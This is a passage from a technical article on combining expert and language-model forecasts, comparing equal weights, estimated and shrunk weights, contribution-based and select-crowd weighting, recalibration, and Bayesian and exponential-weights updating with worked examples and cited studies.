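Suppose that the errors are uncorrelated and the standard deviations are still 1 and 1.2. The best weight for the more accurate expert is 1.44/2.44 = 0.59, and the pool's mean squared error is 0.590. With equal weights it is 0.610. Perfect knowledge of the experts' accuracy would reduce the mean squared error by about 3%.

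An estimated weight will differ from the best weight, and a difference of d raises the mean squared error by d²(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂), which is 2.44d² in this example. Equal weights differ from the best weights by 0.09, which raises the error by 0.020. An estimated weight that is off by 0.09 in either direction raises the error by the same amount, so it does no better than equal weights.

The analyst needs about 29 past errors per expert, or more than seven years of quarterly forecasts, to do as well on average as equal weighting. This assumes that all the errors are normal and independent, and that the analyst puts each expert's average squared past error into the formula with ρ set to zero. With n past errors per expert, a large-sample approximation gives the estimated weight a variance of 4w²(1 − w)²/n, or 0.234/n. Estimating the weight therefore raises the expected squared error of the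 combined forecast by 2.44 times this variance, or 0.571/n, which equals the gain from the best weight when n is about 29.

The number of past errors the analyst needs to break even depends heavily on how much the experts differ in accuracy. If the second expert's standard deviation were 1.1, the analyst would need about 109, and if it were 1.5, only about 5, though the approximation is rough for so few. Short records are therefore enough to identify large differences, but small ones take so long to measure that the effort is seldom worthwhile.

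### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have long found that simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) describes a 2004 study in which Stock and Watson combined forecasts of output growth in seven developed countries. The forecasts came from many small models, each based on one economic variable, and the simple average was among the best ways to combine them. Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods". This is puzzling because a method that estimates the best weights can choose equal ones, so with enough data it should never do noticeably worse.

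The finding has held up in later work, though not everywhere. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that an equally weighted combination came third for yearly series in the M4 forecasting competition. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, however, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found that two beat the unweighted average.

The usual explanation of the puzzle, as in the worked example, is that weights estimated from limited data contain errors. Smith and Wallis (2009) gave this explanation in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* and supported it with simulations and by re-examining an earlier study by Stock and Watson. Claeskens and colleagues stated it more generally. If the estimated weight is independent of the new forecasts, the pool's error variance rises by the variance of the weight times the variance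 of the difference between the two forecasts.

They also ran a simulation, based on one by Smith and Wallis, of a series in which each value depends on the two before it. One forecaster uses only the latest value and the other only the value before that. The analyst has 30 observations from which to set the weights. These are three of the cases, each of which they repeated a million times:

| Mean squared errors of the two forecasters | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation | Estimated weights, full formula |
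|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 and 1.19 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.96 and 1.49 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 5.26 and 2.32 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

When the forecasters are equally accurate, the full formula does 3.5% worse than equal weights. In the middle case, the two do equally well. When one forecaster's mean squared error is more than twice the other's, both sets of estimated weights do about 15% better than equal weights. But using the better forecaster alone would have done almost as well, so most of that gain comes from giving the worse one less than half the weight.

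The table also supports Smith and Wallis's advice to ignore the correlation between experts' errors when estimating weights. Correlations are hard to estimate well enough for the full formula, and Clemen and Winkler (1986) had already warned that the problem is worst when correlations are high. For two equally accurate experts whose errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the weight the full formula estimates from 30 past errors each has a standard error of about 0.40, so it falls below 0 or above 1 about a fifth of the time. Ignoring the correlation reduces the standard error to about 0.04. Even so, the full formula raises the mean squared error by only about 3%, because experts with highly correlated errors give similar forecasts.

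### How much there is to gain

An increase of 3% matters only if the possible gain is of a similar size. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, therefore calculated how much better the best weights could be than equal ones. He assumed that the experts are equally accurate, that no two have negatively correlated errors and that the best weights are not negative. Under these conditions, equal weights give a mean squared error at most 11% higher than the best weights do for three experts, and at most 25% higher for four.

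In a worst case for three experts, each has an error variance of 1, the first two have uncorrelated errors, and the third's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of each of the others. The equal pool then has a mean squared error of 5/9, or about 0.556, while the best pool ignores the third expert and has an error of 0.5. This case is unlikely, and the possible gain from unequal weights shrinks quickly as the correlation between the first two experts' errors rises, falling below 5% when that correlation is 0.4.

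According to Elliott, estimating the weights raises the mean squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, where m is the number of experts and T the number of past questions. If weighting three experts could reduce the error by 5%, the analyst would need about 40 past questions for that gain to offset the error added by estimating the weights. Elliott calls this fraction a lower bound, because occasional large errors or changes in the experts' relative accuracy would raise it.

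The bound assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, so it limits only what an analyst could gain by exploiting correlations between their errors. It does not limit the gain from giving more weight to a better expert, which is the main reason for keeping track records. Elliott defends the assumption with data from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which economists forecast the US economy every quarter. He found that the forecasters' error variances were similar and that only one of 1,229 pairs had negatively correlated errors.

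He also compared the methods on 9,015 groups of three forecasters who had at least 15 quarters in common. He set the weights on the first two-thirds of each group's forecasts and tested them on the rest. Equal weights beat estimated ones in 64% of the groups. A later revision, Elliott and Liao (2025), *Combining Forecasts*, covered 6,648 groups with more than 40 quarters in common, and equal weights won in only about half of them. The longer records may explain the change, since they should improve estimated weights, but the two samples also cover different years. The same forecasters appear in many groups, so the results are much weaker evidence than thousands of independent groups would provide.

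Elliott and Liao give another reason why weights are hard to estimate. Part of every expert's error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. These shocks make past errors noisier, and better weights cannot remove them. In the two-expert example, the gain from the best weights stays at 0.020 if an unforeseeable shock with a variance of 1 affects both experts on every question, but by their formula the loss from estimating the weights becomes 1.59/n. The analyst would then need about 80 past errors for the gain to offset that loss. The problem is often severe for yes/no questions, since even a perfectly informed expert who says 0.6 will be off by 0.4 or 0.6.

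### Tests that cannot tell

In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) give a different explanation. Forecasts in economics often come from statistical models, and researchers usually combine them in two steps. They first fit each model to the data separately, then choose the weights while holding the fitted models fixed. Frazier and colleagues show that the standard tests of forecast accuracy then have little power to distinguish one set of weights from another.

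In simulations of two models, the best weight for the first was 0.25, so equal weights were clearly wrong. Yet with fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the advantage of estimated weights less than half the time. A study that finds estimated weights no better than equal ones may therefore have had too little data to detect a difference.

Their remedy is to fit the models and the weights together, choosing every parameter to make the combined forecast accurate. A model that would do badly alone can then capture what the others miss. When they applied this to daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, the puzzle disappeared. But this works only if the analyst can refit the models, which is impossible when the forecasts come from people.

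Frazier and colleagues also found that errors in the weights have almost no effect on measured accuracy in large samples. This finding is more consistent with the usual explanation than it appears. The loss from a wrong weight depends on the square of the error, so small mistakes near the best weight do very little harm. Estimation error is then a small disadvantage, but the possible gain from unequal weights is often small as well. The puzzle is therefore weaker evidence for equal weighting, because the choice of weights hardly mattered in many of these comparisons.

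### Using current forecasts as well as records

*Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) reports a large comparison that tested three methods based only on past performance. The first weights each expert in inverse proportion to their past mean squared error. The second averages only the experts whose inclusion has improved the crowd's forecast. The third uses the full Bates–Granger formula but assumes the same correlation for every pair of experts.

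Their own method also looks at the current forecasts. If expert i forecasts xᵢ, the average forecast is x̄ and the expert's record suggests a weight of sᵢ, one version chooses the weights that minimise

Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ)².

The first term takes weight from experts who are far from the average, and the second pulls the weights towards those based on past accuracy. The analyst chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two terms, by trying different values on past questions. Suppose three economists forecast growth of 2%, 2.5% and 4.5%, and the weights based on their records are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. With λ = 1, the weights become 0.30, 0.48 and 0.22, and the pooled forecast falls from 3.15% to 2.78%. The economist with the best record loses almost half her weight because she disagrees with the others. Su and colleagues acknowledge the risk that this would be a mistake if she knew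 something the others didn't.

Their first test used the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025. For each quarter, they used the previous 16 quarters to set the weights, then forecast three indicators for that quarter and the next. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the simple mean, averaged over the two horizons. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Method | GDP growth | Change in unemployment | Inflation |
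|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of past squared error | −0.3% | +4.2% | −3.7% |
| Contribution to the crowd | −1.1% | −48.3% | −5.0% |
| Common correlation | −0.5% | −0.4% | −2.2% |
| Records and current forecasts | +4.1% | +5.7% | +2.5% |

The methods that used only records did worse than the simple mean in eight of the nine cases. Most of the differences are small, but the contribution method did much worse on unemployment. Su and colleagues suggest that records are a poor guide in this survey because forecasters keep joining and leaving. Their own method beat the mean on all three indicators, though its advantage for GDP growth was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

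Weighting by track record did better in the second test, which used forecasts that teams had submitted to the M5 competition for 28 days of Walmart sales. Su and colleagues set the weights on the first 21 days and tested them on the last seven, for 154 series and groups of 5 to 50 teams. The three methods based on records mostly beat the simple mean, by up to about 4%. But with five teams, two of the three did worse than the mean, by 0.8% and 3.3%. The combined method was 2.3% better than the mean with five teams and 4.7% better with ten.

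Methods that relied more heavily on the track record did worse than the simple mean. Picking the team with the best recent record for each series was about 10% worse with five teams and 12% worse with ten. Ridge regression, which allowed negative weights and did not require the weights to sum to one, was 24% worse with five teams and 58% worse with ten.

Neither test is conclusive. The 154 sales series overlap because they total the same sales in different ways, such as by shop or department. The groups also included only the teams that had finished highest in the competition, and that ranking depended on the same 28 days. Excluding weak forecasters in advance favours the simple mean. Even so, both tests indicate that modest adjustments for past accuracy usually make little difference, while relying entirely on the record can make forecasts much less accurate.

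### Going only part of the way

If estimated weights are too noisy and equal weights ignore real differences, an analyst can compromise. In 1990 Diebold and Pauly proposed what statisticians call shrinkage, in which each weight is an average of the estimated weight and the equal one. For two experts, with an estimated weight of ŵ, the first expert gets

½ + k(ŵ − ½),

where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0 the weights are equal, and with k = 1 the analyst uses the estimate unchanged.

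The earlier example shows why shrinking the weights helps. If the true best weight is a distance g from ½ and the estimate has variance v, the best choice is k = g²/(g² + v), and the pool keeps a share k of the possible gain. With 29 past errors, v is about equal to g², so k is about ½. The shrunk weights therefore keep about half the possible gain on average, while the unshrunk weights would gain nothing.

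| Past errors per expert | Equal weights | Estimated weights | Best shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.605 |
| 29 | 0.610 | 0.610 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.610 | 0.596 | 0.595 |

These are mean squared errors under the same assumptions as before, and the best possible result is 0.590. The argument's weakness is that the best k depends on how different the experts are, which the analyst doesn't know. A fixed k avoids this problem. With k = ½, halfway between equal and estimated weights, the analyst needs only about 10 past errors to match equal weighting, instead of 29. If the experts turn out to be equally good, this adds only a quarter as much error as using the estimated weights in full.

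Shrinkage has a mixed record in practice. Su and colleagues tried two shrinkage methods, one of them Diebold and Pauly's, and both did worse than the common-correlation weights. But analysts often shrink weights without calling it that. In *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) explain that forbidding negative weights has the same effect as shrinking the estimated covariances between the experts. Every linear pool forbids negative weights, so it has some protection against the extreme weights that the Bates–Granger formula can produce.

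Elliott proposes a different compromise, which is to try the simple average of every possible subset of experts and use the subset that did best in the past. The analyst decides whether to include each expert but doesn't have to estimate a precise weight. On the 9,015 groups of three forecasters, this was the worst of three methods only 12% of the time, compared with 29% for equal weights and 59% for estimated weights. It was the best method less often than equal weighting (27% against 45%), so its advantage is mainly that it avoids bad results. Hanea and Nane's advice to treat calibration scores above 0.05 as simply good could still work on the same principle, if the experts who pass share the weight equally.

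### When equal weights are a poor choice

Equal weighting does badly when one expert is much worse than another. If two experts' errors are uncorrelated, their simple average is worse than the better expert alone once the weaker expert's errors have a standard deviation more than 1.73 times as large. That threshold falls to 1.30 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.05 when the correlation is 0.9. When experts make mostly the same mistakes, the weaker one's errors rarely cancel the stronger one's, so adding her forecast mainly makes the shared mistakes larger.

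Another problem with equal weighting is that it counts copied forecasts more than once. Suppose two experts have independent errors with a variance of 1, so their average has a mean squared error of 0.5. If a third expert repeats the first one's forecast, the equal pool gives that forecast two-thirds of the weight, and the error rises to 0.556. With ten experts, nine of whom repeat the same source's forecast, the error is 0.82. Individual track records would not help, since every expert has the same accuracy. The analyst has to know, or find out from the errors, that the nine forecasts come from the same source.

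Qian and colleagues describe a case in which equal weights remain wrong no matter how much data there is. One forecaster knows the variable that drives an outcome, and the other always forecasts the long-run average. If that variable accounts for half the variation in the outcome, the equally weighted forecast has a mean squared error 25% higher than the first forecaster's. The second forecaster adds no information, and a fairly short track record would be enough to show this.

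They argue that such cases are rare in published studies because researchers usually discard poor forecasts before comparing methods. Professional forecasters also check their own models before submitting forecasts, and Elliott suspects that those who do badly tend to drop out of surveys. Much of the evidence for equal weights therefore comes from groups already selected for accuracy. Qian and colleagues also suspect publication bias, since a researcher has little reason to draw attention to a simple average that did badly.

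An analyst who screens experts by their track records and then averages the rest equally has already used those records to weight people, since the excluded experts get a weight of zero. The case for equal weights is strongest for the experts who remain, because their accuracy is too similar for a short record to rank them. It is weaker for panels like Cooke's, whose members differ far more in accuracy.

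## The case for weighting forecasters by what they add to the crowd

The example of the nine copied forecasts showed that weights based on accuracy can give too much influence to people who all say the same thing. Someone with a poorer record who makes different mistakes may improve the crowd's forecast more. The Bates–Granger formula allows for this, but it requires the correlation between every pair of experts, and a crowd of 420 has 87,990 pairs. A simpler method is to work out how much worse the crowd's past forecasts would have been without each person.

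### Measuring a contribution

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, define a forecaster's contribution as the average of

S − S₋ⱼ

over the past questions she answered. S is the score of the crowd's average forecast, and S₋ⱼ is its score when forecaster j is left out. They use a score from 0 to 100 on which higher is better, and for yes/no questions it equals 100 times one minus the Brier score. Forecasters who made the crowd worse on average get no weight. The others get weights proportional to their contributions.

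Suppose one expert does her own research, a second copies her, and a third works independently and is less accurate. The table gives their forecasts on four questions and their contributions in Brier points.

| Expert | Q1 (yes) | Q2 (no) | Q3 (yes) | Q4 (no) | Brier score | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.138 | 0.0016 | 9% |
| Copy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.138 | 0.0016 | 9% |
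| Independent | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.165 | 0.0147 | 82% |

Averaging all three forecasters gives a score of 0.1228. Without the copy the score would be 0.1244, and without the independent expert it would be 0.1375. The independent expert made the crowd's score worse on the first three questions, but she improved it by more than that on the fourth, where the others were badly wrong.

A little algebra shows what the method rewards. In a crowd of J people, let p be one person's forecast, m the average of the others and y the outcome. Then, in Brier points,

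J × contribution = [(m − y)² − (p − y)²] + (1 − 1/J)(p − m)².

The term in square brackets is her accuracy relative to the others' average, and the last term is a bonus for disagreeing with them. A forecaster can be less accurate than the others' average and still contribute, if she differs from it enough. Someone who always repeats that average contributes nothing, however accurate it is.

The example also shows two weaknesses. The expert who did the research loses as much weight as the one who copied her, because the formula doesn't distinguish between them. The formula also gives the independent expert too much weight. Her best weight on these four questions would have been 37%, close to the third she had in the plain average, and the weighted pool scores 0.144, worse than that average. A contribution measures what happens when someone joins or leaves an equally weighted crowd, which is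 different from how much weight that person should have.

### How contribution weights have performed

Budescu and Chen first tried the method on volunteers who forecast current events on a public website. They used the 420 people who had answered at least 10 of 104 questions, and for each question they set the weights on the other 103. These are the results, converted to Brier scores:

| Method | Brier score |
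|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 0.117 |
| Equal weights, positive contributors only | 0.135 |
| Equal weights, all 420 | 0.163 |
| Accuracy weights, best 220 | 0.199 |
| Accuracy weights, all 420 | 0.227 |

About 60% of the improvement over equal weights came from dropping forecasters who had made the crowd less accurate, and the rest came from weighting those who remained.

The poor result for accuracy weights is suspicious. Even someone who always forecasts 0.5 gets 75 points out of 100, so weights proportional to these scores would be fairly similar, and the pool would stay close to the simple average. Weights that performed this badly must have been far more uneven. The result may therefore be due more to how Budescu and Chen turned scores into weights than to any weakness of accuracy as a guide.

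The comparison with equal weights is more convincing, because Budescu and Chen repeated it on 90 later questions and updated the weights as each one resolved. Contribution weights did better on 71 of the 90. The mean Brier score fell from 0.164 to 0.121, a 26% reduction, although Budescu and Chen report an improvement of 39%. But on the 16 economic questions, the score worsened from 0.163 to 0.214.

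They then tested contribution weights on professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. For inflation, contribution weights scored 61.0 and equal weights 57.9, while a baseline that spread the probability evenly over all seven possible ranges would have scored 57.1. For economic growth, neither method beat that baseline. Of the 76 forecasters with at least ten inflation forecasts, an accuracy cut-off would have excluded 15 who scored below the baseline on their own but improved the crowd on average.

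Su and colleagues had less success with contribution weights in the American equivalent of this survey. The results may be mixed partly because the method can only find expertise that exists. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that ran large forecasting tournaments, reported in a presentation that contribution weights worked best when forecasters had received training or worked in teams.

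### Averaging the best few

Contribution weights still require a separate estimate for every forecaster. In *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick propose a simpler method of ranking forecasters by past accuracy and taking the plain average of the best few. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, they found that a select crowd of five was accurate under a wide range of conditions.

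Five can be enough because forecasters share many of their errors. If k forecasters each have a mean squared error of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average has a mean squared error of

v[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.60v for five forecasters and 0.51v for fifty. Adding the other 45 people reduces the error by only 15%, so five people whose individual errors are more than 15% smaller will beat the full crowd. The next table gives the advantage a select crowd needs to match a crowd of 50, assuming the members of each crowd are equally accurate.

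| Size of select crowd | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 49% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% | 11% |
| 5 | 40% | 15% | 4% |
| 10 | 23% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 | 10% | 3% | 1% |

The best five will easily have the advantage they need if skill varies widely, but a larger group is better if it varies little. Part of any lead in a short record is also luck. Suppose the top five look 30% better than the crowd but half of that is luck. Their real advantage is 15%, which at a correlation of 0.5 is only enough to match the full crowd. A group of ten would need an advantage of just 7% to match the crowd, so it is a safer choice when records are short.

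Budescu and Chen found a similar pattern in the European inflation forecasts when they ranked people by contribution instead of accuracy. The unweighted average of the top six forecasters scored 62.6, better than the contribution-weighted average of everyone with a positive contribution. With fewer than three people, the score fell below the whole crowd's. Budescu and Chen chose six after trying every group size on the same forecasts, so the choice benefited from hindsight.

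### Elite forecasters in polls and markets

The Good Judgment Project tested select crowds on a much larger scale. It recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, and each year it invited the top 2% to become "superforecasters". Selecting them helps only if their accuracy persists. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) compared superforecasters with crowds about three times as large on 136 questions from the final season.

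Some forecasters in each crowd worked in teams and stated probabilities in a poll. Others traded in a prediction market, where a contract pays a fixed sum if the event happens and its price serves as the crowd's probability. The scores below use Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2.

| | Larger crowd | Elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Poll, simple average | 0.228 | 0.166 |
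| Poll, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |

The full algorithm favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people who showed signs of skill, and moved the result away from 0.5. The most accurate forecaster got 13 to 16 times the weight of the median one. These adjustments reduced the larger crowd's score by 11% and the elite crowd's by 6%. Using the elite crowd instead of the larger one reduced the score of the simple average by 27%. The difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant.

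Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the elite forecasters attended workshops, and those in the polls also had elite teammates. But traders in the markets worked alone, and the elite market still beat the larger one by 20%. The elite crowd also didn't have to be large. Atanasov and colleagues sampled ten pairs of elite teams, with 24 to 28 people in each pair, and averaged the forecasts within each pair. All ten pairs beat the larger crowd's full algorithm, with a mean score of 0.176.

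This is good evidence for choosing people by accuracy when there are thousands of candidates and more than a hundred questions a year to test them on. It doesn't show whether choosing them by contribution would have worked better, and Atanasov and colleagues themselves caution that a forecaster's rank differs from her contribution to the crowd.

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, help explain why small crowds do so well. Using data from the same tournaments, they divided forecasting errors into bias, noise (variation in the forecasts unrelated to the event) and missing information. For untrained forecasters 30 days before the outcome was known, simple averaging improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise. It also increased bias and lost some information, which worsened the score by about 0.02. Enlarging the crowd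 from 5 people to 75 brought only a small further gain, mostly from less noise.

### What no set of weights can correct

Averaging treats all disagreement as noise. When people disagree because they know different things, the average loses some of what they know. Changing the weights does not solve this, because Ranjan and Gneiting's result holds for any weights. In the earlier example with two independent clues, every weighted average of 0.7 and 0.7 is 0.7, but the correct forecast is 0.9.

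Recalibrating that pool, so that 0.7 becomes 0.9 and 0.3 becomes 0.1, lowers its Brier score from 0.19 to 0.17. The correction gains as much as the pooling did, and more than any change of weights could. A common formula for it is

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ],

where p is the pooled probability and a value of a above 1 moves it away from 0.5. In the example, the right value of a is about 2.6.

Recalibration also makes better use of a short record than weighting does, because the analyst estimates only one or two numbers from the whole crowd's past forecasts, rather than one for each person. Atanasov and colleagues applied the formula to the elite market with a = 1.32, the value that had worked best in the previous season. This improved the market's score by 7%, from 0.173 to 0.161, without changing anyone's influence.

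The right correction depends on how much information the forecasters share. If both had seen the same clue, 0.7 would have been correct, and moving it to 0.9 would have made the forecast overconfident. In the polls, Atanasov and colleagues fitted a value of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones. The correction can also make forecasts worse if the forecasters are already overconfident, so an analyst needs past outcomes to choose the correction.

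### Pools of language models

Language models allow larger tests of these ideas, because dozens of them can answer the same questions. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, an ongoing test on real events. They formed 16 overlapping groups of models, each with more than 1,000 questions in common. In each group they identified the most accurate model, then tried to match its accuracy by combining the forecasts of two others. They tried every possible pair, 1,121 in all, setting the weights on half of the questions and scoring the pairs on the other half.

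In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair with learned weights matched or beat the best model, compared with 8 groups when the pairs had equal weights. Of all the individual pairs, only 315 (28%) matched or beat the best model with learned weights, and 70 (6%) did so with equal weights.

The figure of 11 groups shows that good pairs existed, but it doesn't show that anyone could have picked them in advance. Peng and colleagues set the weights on separate data, but they chose the best pair in each group by its score on the test questions. The largest group had 136 pairs, so some could have come out ahead by luck. They also chose the best single model on the test questions, which made it harder to beat, but there were far fewer models than pairs. They divided the questions at random, so closely related questions could fall in both halves, which would favour learned weights.

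Much of the gain may come from recalibration. The learned weights did not have to sum to one, so they could raise or lower every forecast. In one group, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, weighted 0.45, and Mistral Large, weighted 0.23. When both models forecast 0.9, the combined forecast is 0.61. This pair scored 0.152, against 0.180 for the best single model. In the five groups where Peng and colleagues saw the clearest gains, the best pair's weights summed to between 0.66 and 0.79, so they cut the forecasts by a fifth to a third. This helps if the models tend to overestimate the chance of a yes.

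Peng and colleagues checked this explanation by recalibrating each of the weaker models separately. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest original one in 7 of the 16 groups, but it matched the best pair in only 2. They conclude that pairing adds something beyond recalibration. But they corrected the single models by a different method, fitted to a different score, and they compared the pairs with an uncorrected best model. A fairer test would rescale the single models the same way as the pairs.

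Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked more directly at what each model adds. Five models answered 113 yes/no questions from a 2025 Metaculus forecasting tournament. The researchers tried all 101 possible sets of five forecasts with at most three from any one model. The best set had two forecasts from an open model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

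They then removed each model in turn and looked for the best team without it. On their scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the best team's score by 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model on its own, because its forecasts were less like the others'. Removing the fine-tuned model lowered the score by 0.6, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1.

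Aitchison and colleagues used the same 113 questions to choose the best teams and to score them, and they give no confidence intervals. They consider the ranking of the models robust and the exact figures only indicative, but even the ranking could depend on very few questions. Under their score, raising the team's forecast from 5% to 20% on one event that then happened would add almost 1.8 points to the average, more than Grok 4's entire advantage.

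GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro have low values because each can take the other's place, just as the original expert and her copy each seemed almost worthless in the four-question example. An analyst who dropped both because of these values could lose much more than 0.2 points.

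## The case for updating weights after every outcome

An analyst who tests a panel once and then keeps the same weights learns nothing from later outcomes. She can instead start with equal weights and revise them after each outcome. In 1965, the statistician Harry Roberts described a simple way to do this using Bayes' theorem. The analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened, then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one. Suppose A, B and C start with equal weights and give the bill probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 of passing. If it passes, their new weights are 50%, 39% and 11%.

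This is the correct calculation if one expert's probabilities are exactly right and the analyst doesn't know whose. It can go wrong when all the experts are mistaken. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening on every occasion, and one expert always says 80% and another 60%.

| Outcomes so far | Weight of the expert who says 0.8 | Weight of the expert who says 0.6 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0.700 |
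| 7 events in 10 | 48% | 52% | 0.697 |
| 70 in 100 | 34% | 66% | 0.668 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.600 |

The equal pool was exactly right throughout, so updating on a thousand outcomes made the forecast worse. Both experts are off by 0.1, but Bayes' theorem slightly favours 0.6 in this case, and that advantage compounds with every outcome. The calculation identifies the best single expert, but here the best forecast was a mixture. *Local prediction pools* (Oelrich, Villani and Ankargren, 2021) explains that, with enough data, Bayesian weights concentrate on one model even if none is right, while weights chosen to give the pool itself the best score usually stay spread over several. In the example, choosing weights by the pool's score would keep them at 50% each.

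### Exponential weights

Bayesian weights are a special case of a rule from online learning, the part of computer science that deals with predictions made one after another. If Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far, her weight is

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / Σ exp(−ηLⱼ).

η is the learning rate. When it is zero, all experts have equal weight, and when it is very high, nearly all the weight goes to the expert with the best record so far. Sterkenburg shows in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that with the logarithmic score and η = 1, this weighting rule is exactly the Bayesian rule, because exp(−Lᵢ) is then the product of the probabilities the expert gave to what happened.

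With the Brier score and η = ½, the weights move more slowly. After the bill passes, A, B and C have 37%, 36% and 27% of the weight. If the event happens 700 times in 1,000, the experts who say 0.8 and 0.6 have identical Brier totals, so their weights stay equal. But if it happens 720 times, the one who says 0.8 gets 98% of the weight, although both have the same expected score on the next question. Luck alone produces a deviation at least that large, in either direction, about 18% of the time.

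The main attraction of exponential weights is a guarantee. With the Brier score and η = ½, the pool's total loss never exceeds the best expert's by more than 2 ln N, where N is the number of experts. The proof is short. Let W be the average of exp(−ηLᵢ) over all the experts, which starts at 1. Each new outcome y multiplies W by

Σ wᵢ exp(−η(pᵢ − y)²).

For η = ½, exp(−η(p − y)²) is a concave function of the forecast p between 0 and 1, meaning that its graph bends downwards. The weighted average above is therefore no larger than the value of the function at the pooled forecast. Multiplying these factors over all the questions gives

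W ≤ exp(−ηL_pool).

W is also an average of N positive terms, one of which belongs to the best expert, so

W ≥ exp(−ηL_best)/N.

Combining the two inequalities and taking logarithms gives

L_pool ≤ L_best + (ln N)/η = L_best + 2 ln N.

*Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* (2018) credits Kivinen and Warmuth with the general result, which covers every loss with this kind of concavity for some η.

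The proof works without assuming anything about how the outcomes come about, including that the experts' skill is stable, that the questions are independent or that the future resembles the past. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part i* (2025) describes the setting as a game against the atmosphere, which tries to make the pool do as badly as possible. The bound would hold even if an opponent chose each outcome after seeing all the forecasts.

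### What the guarantee is worth

The permitted regret depends on the number of experts but not the number of questions, so it matters less as the record grows.

| Experts | Maximum total regret | Per question, over 20 | Per question, over 100 | Per question, over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.069 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 0.230 | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.461 | 0.092 | 0.009 |

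With ten experts and 20 questions, the guarantee is almost worthless, because always forecasting 0.5 gives a loss of only 0.25 per question. The guarantee is strong over 1,000 questions. Increasing the number of experts from ten to a hundred only doubles the bound.

An analyst can get a better guarantee by giving up the weighted average. *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice* (2010) explains that squared error allows a learning rate of up to 2 with a different merging formula, which reduces the bound to (ln N)/2. The merged forecast is often close to the weighted average. For two equally weighted experts who say 0.9 and 0.5, it is 0.67 instead of 0.70. Vovk and Zhdanov proved in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (2007) that no method can guarantee a smaller bound. With ten experts, even the best possible method can therefore guarantee only that its total squared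 error will be within 1.15 of the best expert's, or 0.06 per question over 20 questions.

The guarantee limits how much worse the pool can do than the best expert, but it doesn't ensure that the pool is accurate. If ten experts all give 0.9 to events that never happen, the pool's forecast is also 0.9, and it scores 0.81 every time with zero regret. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the pool will beat equal weights. In the opening example, the Bayesian pool has a total logarithmic score of 633.2 over the 1,000 questions (lower is better), which is only 0.7 worse than the better expert, as the corresponding bound of ln N requires. The equal pool would have scored 610.9.

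Exponential weights protect the analyst against disasters. Suppose one expert always says 1, another always says 0, and the outcomes alternate. Each expert scores 0.5 per question on average, where lower is better. An analyst who follows whoever is ahead, and averages the two when they are tied, scores 0.625, because whoever is ahead is always wrong on the next question. Exponential weights score 0.32. Equal weights do better, at 0.25, but they don't protect the analyst if one of the experts turns out to be right every time.

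Vovk and Zhdanov tested several methods on probabilities derived from bookmakers' odds, using eight bookmakers for 6,473 English football matches and four for 10,087 tennis matches. The table gives the largest amount by which each method's total loss, on Brier's original scale, ever exceeded that of the best bookmaker up to that point.

| Method | Football | Tennis |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear merging | 1.16 | 1.20 |
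| Exponential weights, rate with the best guarantee | 1.66 | 2.45 |
| Exponential weights, faster rate | 1.13 | 1.11 |
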